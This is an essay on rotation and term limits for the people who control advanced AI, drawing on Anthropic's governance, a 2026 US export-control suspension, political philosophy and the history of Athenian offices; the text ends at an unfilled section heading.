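# Rotation and Term Limits for Those Who Control Advanced AI

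## What does it mean to rotate control over advanced AI?

Rotation in office means passing a position of power from one person to the next at regular intervals, so that nobody keeps it permanently. Ancient Athenians held most public posts for a single year, and many modern constitutions cap the number of terms a president may serve. The same idea could in principle apply to artificial intelligence. A handful of people in companies and governments decide how developers train the most capable AI systems, who may use them, and when they go on or off the market. These people keep that power for as long as they hold the jobs, shares or passwords that give it to them. Scholars have written very little on whether they should take turns, so most of the argument has to come from political philosophy and the history of government, and applying it to AI is a matter of inference.

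### The vocabulary of rotation

A *holder of control* is a person or small body that can decide on the training, use, release or withdrawal of an advanced AI system. Many holders work at a *frontier developer*, a company or public project that builds the most capable systems. Others are in government.

*Rotation* means regularly passing a position of power from one holder to another, as when professors in a university department take turns as head. A *term limit* is a narrower rule that caps how long, or how many times, one person may hold a position. For example, nobody may be elected US president more than twice. A term limit doesn't determine who comes next, so one party can keep winning an office for decades while each of its leaders obeys the limit.

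A *waiting interval* is a period after leaving a position during which a person may not hold it again. Virginia's constitution, for example, bars governors from serving two terms in a row but allows them to run again later. *Staggered terms* end on different dates so that a body never loses all its members at once; about a third of the seats in the US Senate come up for election every two years. *Sortition* means choosing office-holders by lot, as courts do with jurors.

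These devices are easy to combine in principle. A frontier developer with a board of five could give each director a single five-year term, replace one director a year, draw each new director by lot from a list of qualified people, and bar anyone who leaves from returning for five years. Even then, the board might not control the company's AI.

### Office, ownership and technical access

These rules all apply to offices, and an office is only one source of control over an AI system. Whoever holds an office, such as chief executive, director, trustee or minister, has its authority until the appointment ends.

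Owners exercise control through voting shares, which let them elect the directors who hire and dismiss chief executives. Technical access is the practical ability to run, copy, alter or switch off a system. It includes having the *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, which anyone with enough computing power can use to run it. It also includes control over training runs, as well as administrator rights, which let one user of a computer system decide what the others can do.

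A person can lose a title, voting shares or access to the AI system and keep the other two. A founder who resigns as chief executive but keeps most of the votes can still choose and replace successors. An engineer with administrator rights may have no board seat and very few shares but still be able to copy the weights. Access is the hardest of the three to take back. A company can confirm that it has cancelled a title or bought back a share, but it can hardly be certain that a departing employee has kept no copy of a file.

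Even a leader who is dismissed from an office may return to it. In a Harvard Journal of Law & Technology article on the governance of AI start-ups, Fan and Nguyen recount how OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, ousted its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then rehired him. Altman later also returned to the board.

Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and AI chips, has rotated a top office among a small circle of senior insiders for more than a decade, which shows how much can stay the same when an office changes hands. Under the system that Converge Digest (2012) described, a few executives took turns as chief executive for six months each, while the others remained in the company's "decision-making nucleus". Caixin Global's *Huawei Rings Up Top-Level Management Changes* (2018) recorded a later version, in which three of the four vice-chairmen rotated through a chairman's post every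 six months while the founder, Ren Zhengfei, stayed on as chief executive. According to Huawei's *Notice on Rotating Chair Tenure* (2026), David Wang, who joined the company in 1997, was to head the board and its executive committee from 1 April to 30 September 2026.

### Who the holders are

Company heads are the most visible people who control advanced AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) named Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as the three men "racing hardest to build superhuman AI". Their positions differ. Hassabis, for example, runs a subsidiary and answers to the management of its parent, Alphabet.

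Boards, controlling shareholders and, in some cases, trusts have power over company heads. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to sell shares to the public, describes all three: a trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the directors, and the seven co-founders jointly hold a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Amodei is chief executive, a director and one of the seven co-founders. A term limit on chief executives would therefore remove him from only one of these three positions.

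Heads of state and government agencies also hold control over advanced AI, although they build none of the leading commercial models. Fortune (2026) reported on a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would give the government half the ownership of AI companies. But a government can take a model off the market without owning shares in its developer, as the US Commerce Department did in June 2026.

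According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had signed a letter requiring Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring the models to a foreign person. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everybody.

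The reported reason was that researchers had found a way around the safeguards that keep users from the models' more dangerous hacking abilities, and a US company had alerted officials. Anthropic disputed how serious this was, saying the demonstration it had reviewed turned up only a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. On 26 June a second letter allowed certain "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, the German broadcaster DW reported, and Anthropic announced that Fable 5 would be back worldwide the next day.

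Very few people took part in the decision. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that no such review was needed, according to S&P Global (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted that the government had published neither the order nor its reasons, and called the order's breadth unprecedented. According to Mayer Brown, the department had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Under its earlier guidance, using software remotely did not count as an export. An Anthropic customer sued to have the order set aside.

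For eighteen days, the department used the authority of its office to decide who could use two of the most capable models in the world, without needing shares in Anthropic or a copy of the weights. The government also asked OpenAI to restrict its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. By August, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), officials had completed an unpublished framework for frontier models that was voluntary in name only. Rotation rules that apply only to companies would not affect this kind of government control.

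### Existing limits on tenure

In December 2026, a short search of the web and research preprints found no proposal to limit how long a person may control an advanced AI system. The search did not cover statutes or the internal rules of most developers, so it may have missed an existing limit.

The two-term limit on US presidents covers their power over AI along with their other powers, though its drafters did not have AI in mind. A commerce secretary has no fixed term and serves as long as the president wishes. When either leaves, the successor inherits the same export-control powers.

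Trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust serve one-year terms so that their fellow trustees re-evaluate them often, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Anthropic has announced the departure of Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson, who had both served since the trust began. Unless another rule caps the number of renewals, a one-year term is an annual review by colleagues rather than a term limit.

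The founders' special share has no fixed end date. It disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the joint holding for 90 days, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). If all seven stay, they can keep it for life, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz expects them to largely run the company "indefinitely" (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026).

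Some published proposals resemble rotating control over AI. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a paper that borrows constitutional checks to restrain AI systems, recommends sunset clauses, under which the systems' decision-making authority would expire on a set date unless someone renewed it. These clauses would not limit how long people could control the systems. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has set out a model in which investors from all over the world could buy into the ventures developing artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work), under rules that a government defines. That would spread ownership among many people at the same time, whereas rotation passes power from one holder to the next.

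### What rotation is for

People who favour rotation want it for three different reasons, and a scheme that serves one of them well may serve another badly.

One aim of rotation is to share power. If power over others is a good that people have some claim to, or a burden on those who lack it, taking turns lets more people hold it. Another aim is to prevent *entrenchment*, in which an incumbent gradually builds up the means to stay in power or to keep ruling through others. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warned that those who control powerful AI systems would have incentives to reinforce their own power and avoid distributing it. Rotation may also limit the damage one person can do, because a bad holder has only a few years and a better successor can repair some of the harm.

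Sharing power requires many holders, short terms and a wide pool of candidates, perhaps with sortition to keep the pool open. Preventing entrenchment requires only that each incumbent leave and stay out for a while, and a dozen insiders can satisfy that by taking turns, without sharing power with anyone else. The group may even become more entrenched, since no single member becomes conspicuous enough to provoke resistance. Very short terms also make newcomers depend on whoever runs the machines. Frequent rotation of directors could therefore give real control to engineers and administrators, who keep their technical access because term limits don't apply to it.

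The aims of rotation conflict most sharply over damage, because sharing control among more people can make catastrophe more likely. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 2% of candidates are reckless enough to do irreparable harm soon after taking control of an advanced AI system, and that no vetting can identify them. A single permanent holder then brings a 2% risk. Ten successive holders, each serving a year, bring a risk of 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, because each handover is a new draw from the same pool.

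The result depends on treating recklessness as a fixed trait. Suppose instead that the danger comes from the post, and that anyone who holds it has a 2% chance of doing such harm each year. Ten years under one person then carries the same risk as ten years under ten people, about 18%. If the yearly risk grows with time in office, because people become arrogant or lose the colleagues who would object, rotation is safer.

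The traditional case for term limits relies on that last assumption and has mostly concerned harms that build up slowly, such as favouritism, corruption and the capture of courts, which a successor has some chance of undoing. An advanced AI system might let whoever controls it do something in a week that no successor could undo. This includes causing *lock-in*, in which a state of affairs is fixed so firmly that it will very probably last for an extremely long time. A fixed term offers little protection against such harm, so more depends on who gets the post and whether anyone else can stop them.

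## Does taking turns in power make people equals?

Rotation counts as sharing power only if it benefits the people who are out of office, who at any moment are nearly everybody. Its defenders can argue that it does so in two ways. The duration claim is that short terms mean nobody is ruled by the same person for long. The reciprocity claim is that rulers and ruled are equals if they regularly change places.

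A system can keep terms in power short without giving everyone a turn, or the reverse. If a company picked a new chief executive every year from the same twelve insiders, its other employees would soon be free of each boss but would never get a turn as boss. Two castes that swapped places every twenty years would both get a turn, but each would spend twenty years at a time under the other.

Both claims assume that there is something wrong with being under another person's power, even when that person uses it well. The philosopher Niko Kolodny has given the fullest recent defence of that assumption.

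### The complaint against inferiority

In *The Pecking Order*, Kolodny (2023) argues that many familiar political ideas, including democracy, the rule of law and the objection to corruption, stem from a concern to avoid relations of inferiority. He thinks appeals to freedom or fair shares cannot explain these ideas by themselves, because they leave out the *claim against inferiority*, a person's moral complaint against being set beneath another in a social hierarchy.

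In *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?*, a review of the book, Sharp (2023) separates this complaint from two more familiar ones. People can ask others to improve their lives when that requires little sacrifice, and not to invade their bodies or violate their rights. Someone who owns slaves might still meet both demands, at least for a while, by being generous and gentle.

For Kolodny, hierarchy consists of inequalities in power, authority and unearned regard. In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, a set of replies to critics, Kolodny (2025) also distinguishes having power over someone from having more power than they do over other people. Bondage is the extreme case of power over someone, and the slave can identify one superior. Caste is the extreme case of comparative power, in which a member of a low caste may have no individual master but every member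 of the higher caste counts as a superior.

Only human beings can be superiors in this sense. A state has power over its citizens, but the state is, "when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people", and the complaint is about being subordinate to them. By the same reasoning, a complaint about an AI company's power would be about the people who decide what the company does.

Plenty of unequal power seems harmless, such as a teacher's over a class or a doctor's over a patient. Kolodny explains this with *tempering factors*, features of unequal power that make it less of an objectionable hierarchy, or not one at all. Valliere (2025), in *Hierarchy and Anarchy*, a dissertation that criticises Kolodny from an anarchist position, lists six primary factors. Power is less objectionable when

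- it arises in isolated episodes;
- it holds only in certain settings;
- it covers only certain matters;
- the people under it can easily leave;
- people stand as equals at some higher level that regulates it;
- the two parties are equals in another recognised relationship.

Airline passengers have to obey the cabin crew during a flight, but once they leave the plane, passengers and crew are fellow citizens. Several factors together may be enough to make people equals even when one alone is not.

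States lack most of these features, since they regulate a great deal and few people can avoid living under one. Kolodny adds eight secondary factors for offices of this kind. Impersonal reasons must justify the office, and officials should use no more discretion than those reasons require. The rules they make should also bind them. They should answer to the people they govern, who should not have to answer to them. Everyone should have an equal opportunity to influence how officials use their power. Kolodny calls this condition Equal Influence, and his defence of democracy mostly depends on it. The remaining factors require the state to give its citizens equal consideration and a robust form of equal citizenship.

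Whether a holder of control over advanced AI is more like the cabin crew or the state depends on how easily people can escape the holder's power. At present, escape is fairly easy, because a user who dislikes one developer's decisions can often switch to another developer's model. If one system pulled far ahead of the rest, or if hospitals and welfare offices came to depend on it, its holder would be more like the state. This is an inference from Kolodny's theory, which is about human institutions in general.

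Sharp finds the theory impressive but doubts that the complaint against inferiority can be as basic as Kolodny makes it. A claim to a better life rests on an obvious interest in living well, and Kolodny names no comparable interest behind the claim against inferiority. Anyone who thinks hierarchy is bad only for its effects, such as oppression or damaged self-respect, can judge a rotation scheme by whether it reduces them. For Kolodny, a scheme could have excellent effects and still leave most people beneath a few others.

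### What short tenure changes

Sharp thinks Kolodny is too dismissive of rotation and sortition. The review cites a three-page passage on rotation in *The Pecking Order* and describes rotation's benefit as reducing the time someone spends under a particular person's power, which is the duration claim.

Sharp argues that voting alone does not make people equals. A million bondsmen who elected their next master would still be in bondage, and electing an absolute monarch would not make anyone the monarch's social equal. Sharp does not think this refutes Kolodny, who on a careful reading never treats Equal Influence as sufficient. Kolodny also requires regular elections, officials with limited discretion and offices that serve an impersonal purpose. But if political power becomes acceptable through a combination of conditions, there is room to add others. Rotation, sortition and referendums could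 temper hierarchy alongside elections, even if none of them could replace elections. Sharp doubts that Kolodny's brief arguments are decisive against models such as the political theorist Hélène Landemore's "open democracy", which relies heavily on rotation, selection by lot and small assemblies of ordinary citizens.

The 2025 replies answer three other critics, but they could also be used to respond to Sharp. According to Kolodny, representatives act democratically only if they are trying to do something that counts as the people's will, which may be what voters expressed at the last election or what they are likely to express at the next. An official chosen by lot has no instructions from voters, and one who is barred from serving again has no next election to worry about. Rotation could therefore break the connection to voters' will that makes an official's power the public's own.

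This response succeeds against replacing elections with lotteries. It is much weaker against Sharp's modest proposal, because an elected body could set the policy while people with short terms carried it out. A strict two-term limit also preserves the link to voters during the first term. Sharp also doubts that voters in real democracies control their representatives as firmly as Kolodny's ideal requires, and if they don't, there is less control for rotation to weaken.

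A better objection to the duration claim comes from the tempering factors themselves. One factor is whether the inequality is an isolated episode. As Valliere reports it, this covers unequal power that arises by accident or in one-off encounters, as opposed to power "entrenched in an established, ongoing social structure". A rotating office is such a structure because it remains after each holder leaves, even though a two-year boss sounds more episodic than a lifelong one. Kolodny also holds that brevity does not excuse extreme inequalities, such as power over someone's life, and control of an AI system that could do irreversible harm would presumably count as one.

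The factor about escape raises a similar difficulty. Kolodny follows Marx in noting that a worker who can leave any particular employer may still be unable to escape employers as a class. Moving from one relation of inferiority to an equivalent one doesn't count as escape. Similarly, someone who is under one AI trustee until June and another from July has escaped the first trustee but is still subject to a trustee.

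Rotation within a small circle may replace one kind of hierarchy with another. A single permanent holder is everyone else's superior. If twelve insiders take turns instead, nobody has the same superior for long, but all twelve permanently outrank everyone outside the circle because only they will ever hold the post. In Kolodny's terms, this arrangement is less like bondage and more like caste than permanent rule by one person.

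Still, short tenure can make subjection less personal, even though the subjection remains. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026), a critical comparison of Kolodny's theory with its main rival, reports what Kolodny counts as submission to a superior: fear of how that person might use their power, gratitude for their restraint, and behaviour that displays either. A superior who accepts placating gifts is exploiting the relationship. People have more reason to placate a boss who will stay for thirty years than one who leaves next spring, and they have less to gain from it when the next boss may not care whom the last one favoured.

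### Aristotle on ruling in turn

The reciprocity claim is much older. In the *Politics*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle distinguishes a master's rule over slaves from political rule, which free and equal people exercise over one another. Since they cannot all hold office at once, and none has a greater right to it than the rest, they rule and are ruled in turn.

Aristotle gives several reasons for the practice. In Book III he says that a citizen learns to command by obeying, just as someone learns to command cavalry by serving under a cavalry officer. He also describes an earlier time when men took office as a public duty, each trusting that his successor would look after his interests as he had looked after theirs. He complains that the profits of office later made men want to hold it permanently. In Book VI he reports that democrats regard ruling and being ruled in turn as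 part of liberty, so they keep terms short and bar people from holding most offices twice.

Aristotle argues that citizens should take turns ruling because they are already equals. He does not suggest that taking turns would make unequal people equal. He excluded women, slaves and resident foreigners from the rotation and thought some people were slaves by nature. Even among those who qualified, he thought it would be better for the same people always to rule if that were possible, and in Book II he compares rotation to shoemakers and carpenters exchanging trades. He thinks permanent rule is not possible where people are equal by nature, and that taking turns is the fair substitute there.

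Rotation can make the members of a ruling group equal to one another without making outsiders equal to them. In Book V of the Politics, Aristotle recommends that a large ruling class limit its offices to six months so that all its members can share in them, since they form a kind of democracy among themselves. Huawei's executives, who also change places every six months, have the same sort of equality.

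Aristotle's principle therefore supports rotating control over AI only after someone has settled who the equals are. If they are the senior staff of a frontier developer, rotation among a few dozen people could satisfy it. If they are everyone whose life the system affects, the rotation would have to include billions, and whether it could depends on the numbers. But a prior question is whether taking turns would make people equals even if everyone got one.

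### Societies whose members change places

Philosophers have tested whether taking turns makes people equals by imagining societies in which everyone eventually gets the same treatment. Two of the best-known examples come from Dennis McKerlie, and Juliana Bidadanure discussed both in a 2021 book on justice between age groups.

In Unequal City, old people live in miserable, overcrowded homes while the young have lovely ones. Every old resident once had a lovely home, and every young resident will end up in a miserable one. In Swapping Castes, two castes take turns dominating each other, switching every twenty years. Over a lifetime, members of both castes spend equal time as masters and as slaves.

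Nobody in either society has a worse life than anyone else if we compare whole lives. Many egalitarians compare lives this way, for good reasons. Someone who spent freely at thirty may have less at sixty than a friend who saved, and comparing them only at sixty would make that look unfair. A person also stays the same person over time, so a later benefit can make up for an earlier burden. On this whole-lives view, the swapping castes are fully equal, but they are never equal on the rival view, which compares people at each moment.

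Bidadanure keeps both standards and uses them for different things. Her answer is relational, in that people should be able to relate to one another as equals throughout their lives, whatever the lifetime totals. In *Justice Across Ages*, a response to her critics, Bidadanure (2023) explains that inferior standing can't balance out over time the way benefits and burdens can. Someone who has their cleaning done by another person for a month can make up for it by doing that person's cleaning for a month. But a year as somebody's superior doesn't make up for a year as their inferior, because it only adds another year in which one of them is beneath the other.

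Cass (2023), in *Relational and Distributive Equality*, objects to the view that fair shares concern whole lives while equal relations concern each moment, arguing that some fair shares must also hold at every moment. Cass imagines a society that denies free speech only to the old. Everyone has the same amount of free speech over a lifetime, and it is more valuable to the young because they have fewer rivals for attention. But the old still lack something they need to run their own lives, and having had it earlier does not make up for that. By extension, nobody would accept a rotation scheme in which people had rights against an AI system's controllers only during their own turn in power.

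Cass also argues that relationships can look different when viewed over a longer period. Two flatmates might agree that one will do all the housework this year and the other next year, perhaps for efficiency. On any given day one is serving the other, yet they seem to be equals. Children obey their parents but know they will grow up to have the same powers as any adult, so their obedience need not mark them as inferior.

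Bidadanure argues that the flatmates were never unequal in the relevant way, because cleaning for someone doesn't make a person inferior. She adds that if one flatmate could govern the other arbitrarily, changing places every year would not make that acceptable. Cass and Bidadanure describe the housework differently, but they agree that people may take turns doing chores and may not take turns being each other's master.

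Cass also sets out the best case for the opposite verdict, starting from Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's example in which one person serves another for forty years and they then swap roles for forty more. Each is master for forty years, but Cass argues that equal totals don't make them equals over their lives as a whole, because counting years treats power over someone as a good to collect, like income. Egalitarians care about how the two people relate, and the two never relate as equals during those eighty years.

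A better argument is that master and servant relate differently when they know they will swap places. The master has reason to behave decently now, for fear of revenge later. The servant can think, "my turn will come, so we are fundamentally equal." Cass accepts that both effects are real. The arrangement would surely be worse if, at every exchange, each of them lost all memory and expectation of the other role. Never changing places may even be part of what makes someone a master. But as long as the master can restrict the servant's movements or choose the servant's company with impunity, the servant is dominated, even if the master prudently refrains.

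Swapping Castes is a more useful test for rotation in office than Unequal City, because Unequal City has no rulers. Unequal City shows only that something can still be wrong when people's lifetime totals are equal, and people disagree about what that is. Lippert-Rasmussen (2023), in *Moral Equality and Age Discrimination*, notes that the case as described doesn't clearly involve any unequal relationship beyond living in separate areas.

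Swapping Castes counts against both of the opening claims. If the castes swapped every year instead of every twenty, each slave would get away from each master sooner, but there would still be slaves every year. Reciprocity is already perfect, and the objection remains. Where reciprocity does work, as with the flatmates or with professors who take turns as head of department, the people were already equals and the role gives nobody much power over the others. An office that let its holder cut people off from an AI system at will would be more like the castes than the housework.

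Lippert-Rasmussen also doubts that inequality is what makes domination bad. In his example, two people can each shoot the other at any time, and both refrain out of respect. Neither is superior, but the situation is still bad. Bidadanure replies that this is mutual vulnerability, not domination, since any driver could run over any pedestrian and we don't call that a hierarchy. Whoever is right about the word, rotation carries a similar risk, because a perfectly fair scheme might make people equals in the sense that they were all equally exposed to whoever held the post.

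### A series of masters

Philosophers in the republican tradition, which goes back to ancient Rome, define freedom as not depending on another person's will. They call such dependence domination. Pettit holds that one person dominates another by having the power to interfere more or less at will in the other's choices, even without ever using it, and that this is objectionable when it reaches basic liberties such as speech, movement and association. An employee whose boss could dismiss them for their politics depends on the boss's goodwill to speak freely, however tolerant the boss is.

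By this standard, a person under a series of kind masters, each in charge for a short time, is dominated throughout. Two thought experiments illustrate this, though neither is about rotation. Ingham (2021), in *Representative Democracy and Social Equality*, imagines a slave whose owner dies and leaves instructions that the slave may choose the next owner from several candidates. The slave is still a slave after choosing. Ingham also quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who imagines a fair lottery for the job of plantation overseer in which everyone who loses has to work in the gangs. Rotation would mean repeating Anderson's lottery every year. This year's labourers would get another chance at the job, but until the next draw the overseer would have the same power over them as before.

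Ingham concludes that social equality requires equality in arbitrary power, meaning power to decide things according to one's own idiosyncratic preferences. It does not require equal power overall, which no representative government could provide. A judge who is bound by law and whose rulings can be appealed may have great power but very little arbitrary power. On this view, how long officials serve matters less than how much the office lets them act on their idiosyncratic preferences.

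Republicans and Kolodny also disagree about who can wrong people in this way, which affects what rotation can achieve. For Kolodny, the complaint is against being beneath particular human beings, so replacing one of them changes something. For Pettit, a collective such as a state or a corporation can also dominate people. If an AI company can withdraw a service from its customers at will, it can still do so after a new chief executive arrives. Pettit does not discuss rotation, but on his theory a change of personnel alone would leave the customers as dominated as before.

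Pettit's remedies constrain the state, which he says must lose three powers if it is not to dominate its citizens. The first is the power to keep them from leaving, and the remedy is a secure right to leave. The second is the power to single people out, which calls for general and stable laws, consistent interpretation and independent courts. The third is the power to impose whatever general laws it pleases, which a state might do even if it treats like cases alike. Citizens therefore need ways to select those who govern and to contest their decisions in courts, in the media and on the streets.

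Equivalent constraints on whoever controls advanced AI might let customers and public services move to another system and take their data with them. The rules on access would be public, and an independent body could reverse a decision to cut someone off. The people affected would help choose the holder and could challenge major decisions about training and release. These constraints would all have to bind each holder from the first day, because a check that began only at the next handover would not limit the current holder's power.

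Pettit offers a test of whether such constraints work. People who lose out from a decision should have good reason to think that it was just tough luck, and that a properly working system would have made the same decision without anyone's ill will. The US Commerce Department suspended Anthropic's models without explanation, which gave affected users little reason to believe this, although the customer who sued was at least challenging the decision in a way that Pettit wants. Limiting each commerce secretary to two years would not have changed this.

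Rotation is still useful when the constraints are in place. Rules always leave some discretion, and if one person holds it for decades, that person's tastes and friendships will shape a great many decisions. Rotation prevents that. Sharp's modest position, that rotation belongs alongside other devices, holds up quite well against the republican objection. The objection does defeat the reciprocity claim, because a scheme could give everyone a turn at arbitrary power and still leave each person dominated during other people's turns.

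Constraints on those who hold power also have to come from outside them. Pettit complains that Kolodny's conditions on officials could be read as moral ideals that a decent official chooses to meet. Rotation would have the same weakness if it depended on each holder's willingness to leave, because everyone else would be relying on that holder's goodwill.

### The arithmetic of reciprocity

How often would people actually get a turn? If a body has *S* seats with terms of *T* years, then *S* / *T* places open each year on average. Over *Y* years, the time for which a typical person is eligible, that makes *S* × *Y* / *T* places. Dividing them among *N* eligible people gives

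expected turns per person = *S* × *Y* / (*T* × *N*).

The formula assumes that the pool stays the same size and that everyone in it has an equal chance. The table compares a rough estimate for the ancient Athenian council, whose members the city chose by lot, with two invented schemes for a board of nine AI trustees.

| Scheme | Seats | Term | Years eligible | Eligible people | Expected turns each |
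|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athenian council | 500 | 1 year | 30 | about 20,000 men | 0.75 |
| AI trustees from all the world's adults | 9 | 2 years | 50 | 6 billion | about 1 in 27 million |
| AI trustees from a pool of experts | 9 | 2 years | 50 | 5,000 | 0.045, or 4.5% |

The Athenian figure depends on how many men were eligible, which is uncertain. If there were 30,000, it falls to 0.5. It is also an average, and a man could serve twice. Using the higher figure, three-quarters of eligible men would have had a turn if everyone who served did so once, and three-eighths if they all served twice. Either way, an eligible man who never sat on the council would probably have known many who had. Ruling and being ruled in turn was a fair description of life for eligible men.

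Taking turns would not make six billion adults equals, because nine seats with two-year terms make room for only 225 people in fifty years. Matching the Athenian average would take 180 million seats with two-year terms, or terms of about three seconds with nine seats. Any large population would have this problem, with or without AI. If a country of ten million adults copied the Athenian council, with 500 seats and one-year terms, each adult would have a one in 400 chance of serving over fifty years.

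Restricting the pool to 5,000 experts greatly improves each member's odds of serving, but it doesn't achieve reciprocity, because more than 95% of them would never serve. With nine trustees serving two-year terms, the pool would have to shrink to 225 people for members to average one turn each. The experts are also only about one adult in 1.2 million, and everyone else has no chance of serving. Like the small circle, this pool resembles a caste. Expertise may well justify the restriction, but that is an argument from competence, and taking turns adds little to it.

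One might answer that small chances are not a problem if they are equal. This has some support in Valliere's summary of Equal Influence, where what matters to Kolodny is having as much opportunity as anyone else, even if that is hardly any. A vote in a very large election also has very little chance of deciding the result. Kolodny counts unearned differences in regard as part of hierarchy, so an open lottery would at least help by giving no sex, nationality or family a better claim to the post than another.

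But a chance of holding power is different from influence over the people who hold it. Kolodny requires an opportunity that people retain over time. Once the draw is over, nine people make the decisions and everyone else waits two years for another chance. A voter who dislikes what an official is doing can help remove them, and someone with a right of appeal can challenge the decision. Billions of people can have such rights at once, so at this scale, equality between those who hold power and everyone else has to rest mainly on these rights.

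The duration claim holds however many people are in the pool, because how long anyone spends under a particular trustee depends on *T*.

Half of Aristotle's principle also still holds. If nobody may return to office, every ruler will soon be ruled, even though almost none of the ruled will ever rule. A trustee who serves for two years and then lives under the same rules for decades has a reason to leave behind fair rules of access and a working system of appeals. Cass's master, restrained by the thought of next year's servitude, is in a similar position, although a trustee has less to fear from revenge and more from a stranger's ordinary use of the office. The incentive fails if former trustees don't return to the same level as other people, for example because they kept a controlling block of shares or a copy of the model weights.

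## How did Athens, Rome, Venice and Florence limit time in office?

Rulers become ordinary citizens again only if someone can make them leave office. Citizens of four republics worked on this problem for centuries. Athens was a democracy, with short interruptions, from 508 to 322 BC. Rome was a republic from about 509 BC until civil wars destroyed it in the first century BC. A closed nobility governed Venice from 1297 to 1797, and members of the guilds governed Florence for most of the period from 1282 to 1532.

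In all four cities, most high officials served for a year or less. The limits held for long periods in Athens and Venice, but in Rome, generals with armies broke them. In Florence, the Medici family dominated the city for sixty years while other people rotated through the offices.

### Athens

Aristotle reports in *The Athenian Constitution* that Athens shortened the terms of its archons, the city's chief magistrates, from life to ten years and then to one. Early in the sixth century BC, an archon named Damasias stayed in office for two years and two months, until his opponents drove him out by force. The Athenians divided the post among ten men from three social groups for the following year.

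By the fourth century BC the Athenians were choosing nearly all their administrators by lot, from market inspectors to the board that ran the prison, usually for a year. A man could hold each of these posts only once in his life, but he could serve twice on the Council of 500, which prepared business for the Assembly of all citizens. The Athenians probably allowed the second term because they would otherwise have run short of men. With about 20,000 eligible men, only some 670 would have reached the qualifying age each year, and the Council alone needed 500.

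Every Athenian official had to pass a public examination before taking office. The Council asked a future archon who his parents and grandfathers were, where his family tomb was, whether he treated his parents well, and whether he had paid his taxes and gone on campaign. Anyone could then accuse him, and a court had the final vote. These questions established that he was a citizen in good standing, but none concerned his ability to do the job.

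When an Athenian official left office, ten auditors chosen by lot examined his accounts and brought them before a jury. If the jury convicted him of stealing public money or taking bribes, he paid back ten times the amount. Any citizen then had three more days to bring a charge of misconduct. Most courts had 500 jurors, and several rounds of lots decided who sat in which court, so that nobody could pack a jury or bribe it beforehand.

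Smaller bodies were easier to corrupt. Villages and neighbourhoods used to fill some posts by lot from among their own members, but they sold the posts, so the Athenians moved most of these draws to the ten tribes, which were much larger.

The historian Josiah Ober estimates in *Learning from Athens* that the city had about a quarter of a million people, of whom around 30,000 were adult male citizens. The other 88%, who included all women, slaves and resident foreigners, could not hold office. The law also barred the poorest citizens from office, but by Aristotle's day candidates did not admit to belonging to that class. The city paid councillors five obols a day, which made it easier for working men to serve.

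Oligarchs overthrew the democracy twice, in 411 and 404 BC, after disasters in the war against Sparta. Neither coup began with an ordinary official who refused to step down. The two regimes each lasted not much more than a year, and after each one the Athenians went back to selection by lot and annual terms. The system ended in 322 BC, when the Macedonians defeated Athens and restricted political rights to the better-off.

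### The exemption for generals

The Athenians did not apply the limit to their military commanders. Each year the Assembly elected ten generals by open vote, and the same man could win any number of times. *Constitution of the Athenians*, a pamphlet by an anonymous critic of democracy, wrongly attributed to Xenophon, explains why. It says that ordinary people did not want to be chosen by lot for posts that could save or ruin the whole city, and thought they gained more by leaving these to the most influential men. It adds that they were keener on salaried posts.

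The author despised the poor and readily attributed selfish motives to them, but his explanation fits the rules. The Athenians filled posts by lot where an ordinary citizen could do the work and colleagues could correct mistakes. They held elections for posts where one man's mistake could lose a war, and for a few financial posts, including military treasurer.

Athenian generals had no term limit, but in each of the ten periods of the Athenian political year, the Assembly voted on whether they were doing their duty. A general who lost the vote lost his command and went on trial, and he got his command back if the jury acquitted him.

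Pericles shows how much power a man could gain under these rules. Plutarch's life of Pericles credits him with at least fifteen years of unbroken supremacy, maintained by winning the generalship every year. The classicist K. J. Dover noted in *ΔΕΚΑΤΟΣ ΑΥΤΟΣ* (published online in 2013) that it is open to dispute whether Pericles ever had legal powers above those of the other nine generals. He owed his influence largely to his ability to persuade the Assembly, and he would have kept that ability without the office.

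In 430 BC, with plague in the city and the war going badly, the Athenians removed Pericles from office and fined him. Thucydides writes in *History of the Peloponnesian War* (1914 translation) that they soon elected him general again and put all their affairs in his hands. He died in 429 BC.

The Athenians did have a remedy for excessive influence. Once a year they could hold an ostracism, a vote in which the most unpopular politician had to leave the city for ten years without charge or trial. But in the 440s BC they used it against Pericles' chief rival, who had been the main check on him, and Pericles was supreme for the next fifteen years.

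A century later Demosthenes, in the *Exordia* (1949 translation), complained that the Athenians passed laws against serving twice as a city commissioner, a minor official in charge of the streets, but let the same men be generals all the time. He saw some excuse for keeping commanders who were on active service, but none for keeping those who did nothing. Still, none of the democracy's generals made himself a tyrant. Each shared command with nine others, the Assembly could recall them, and many of the men they led were fellow citizens who could vote.

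### Ober on what rotation taught the Athenians

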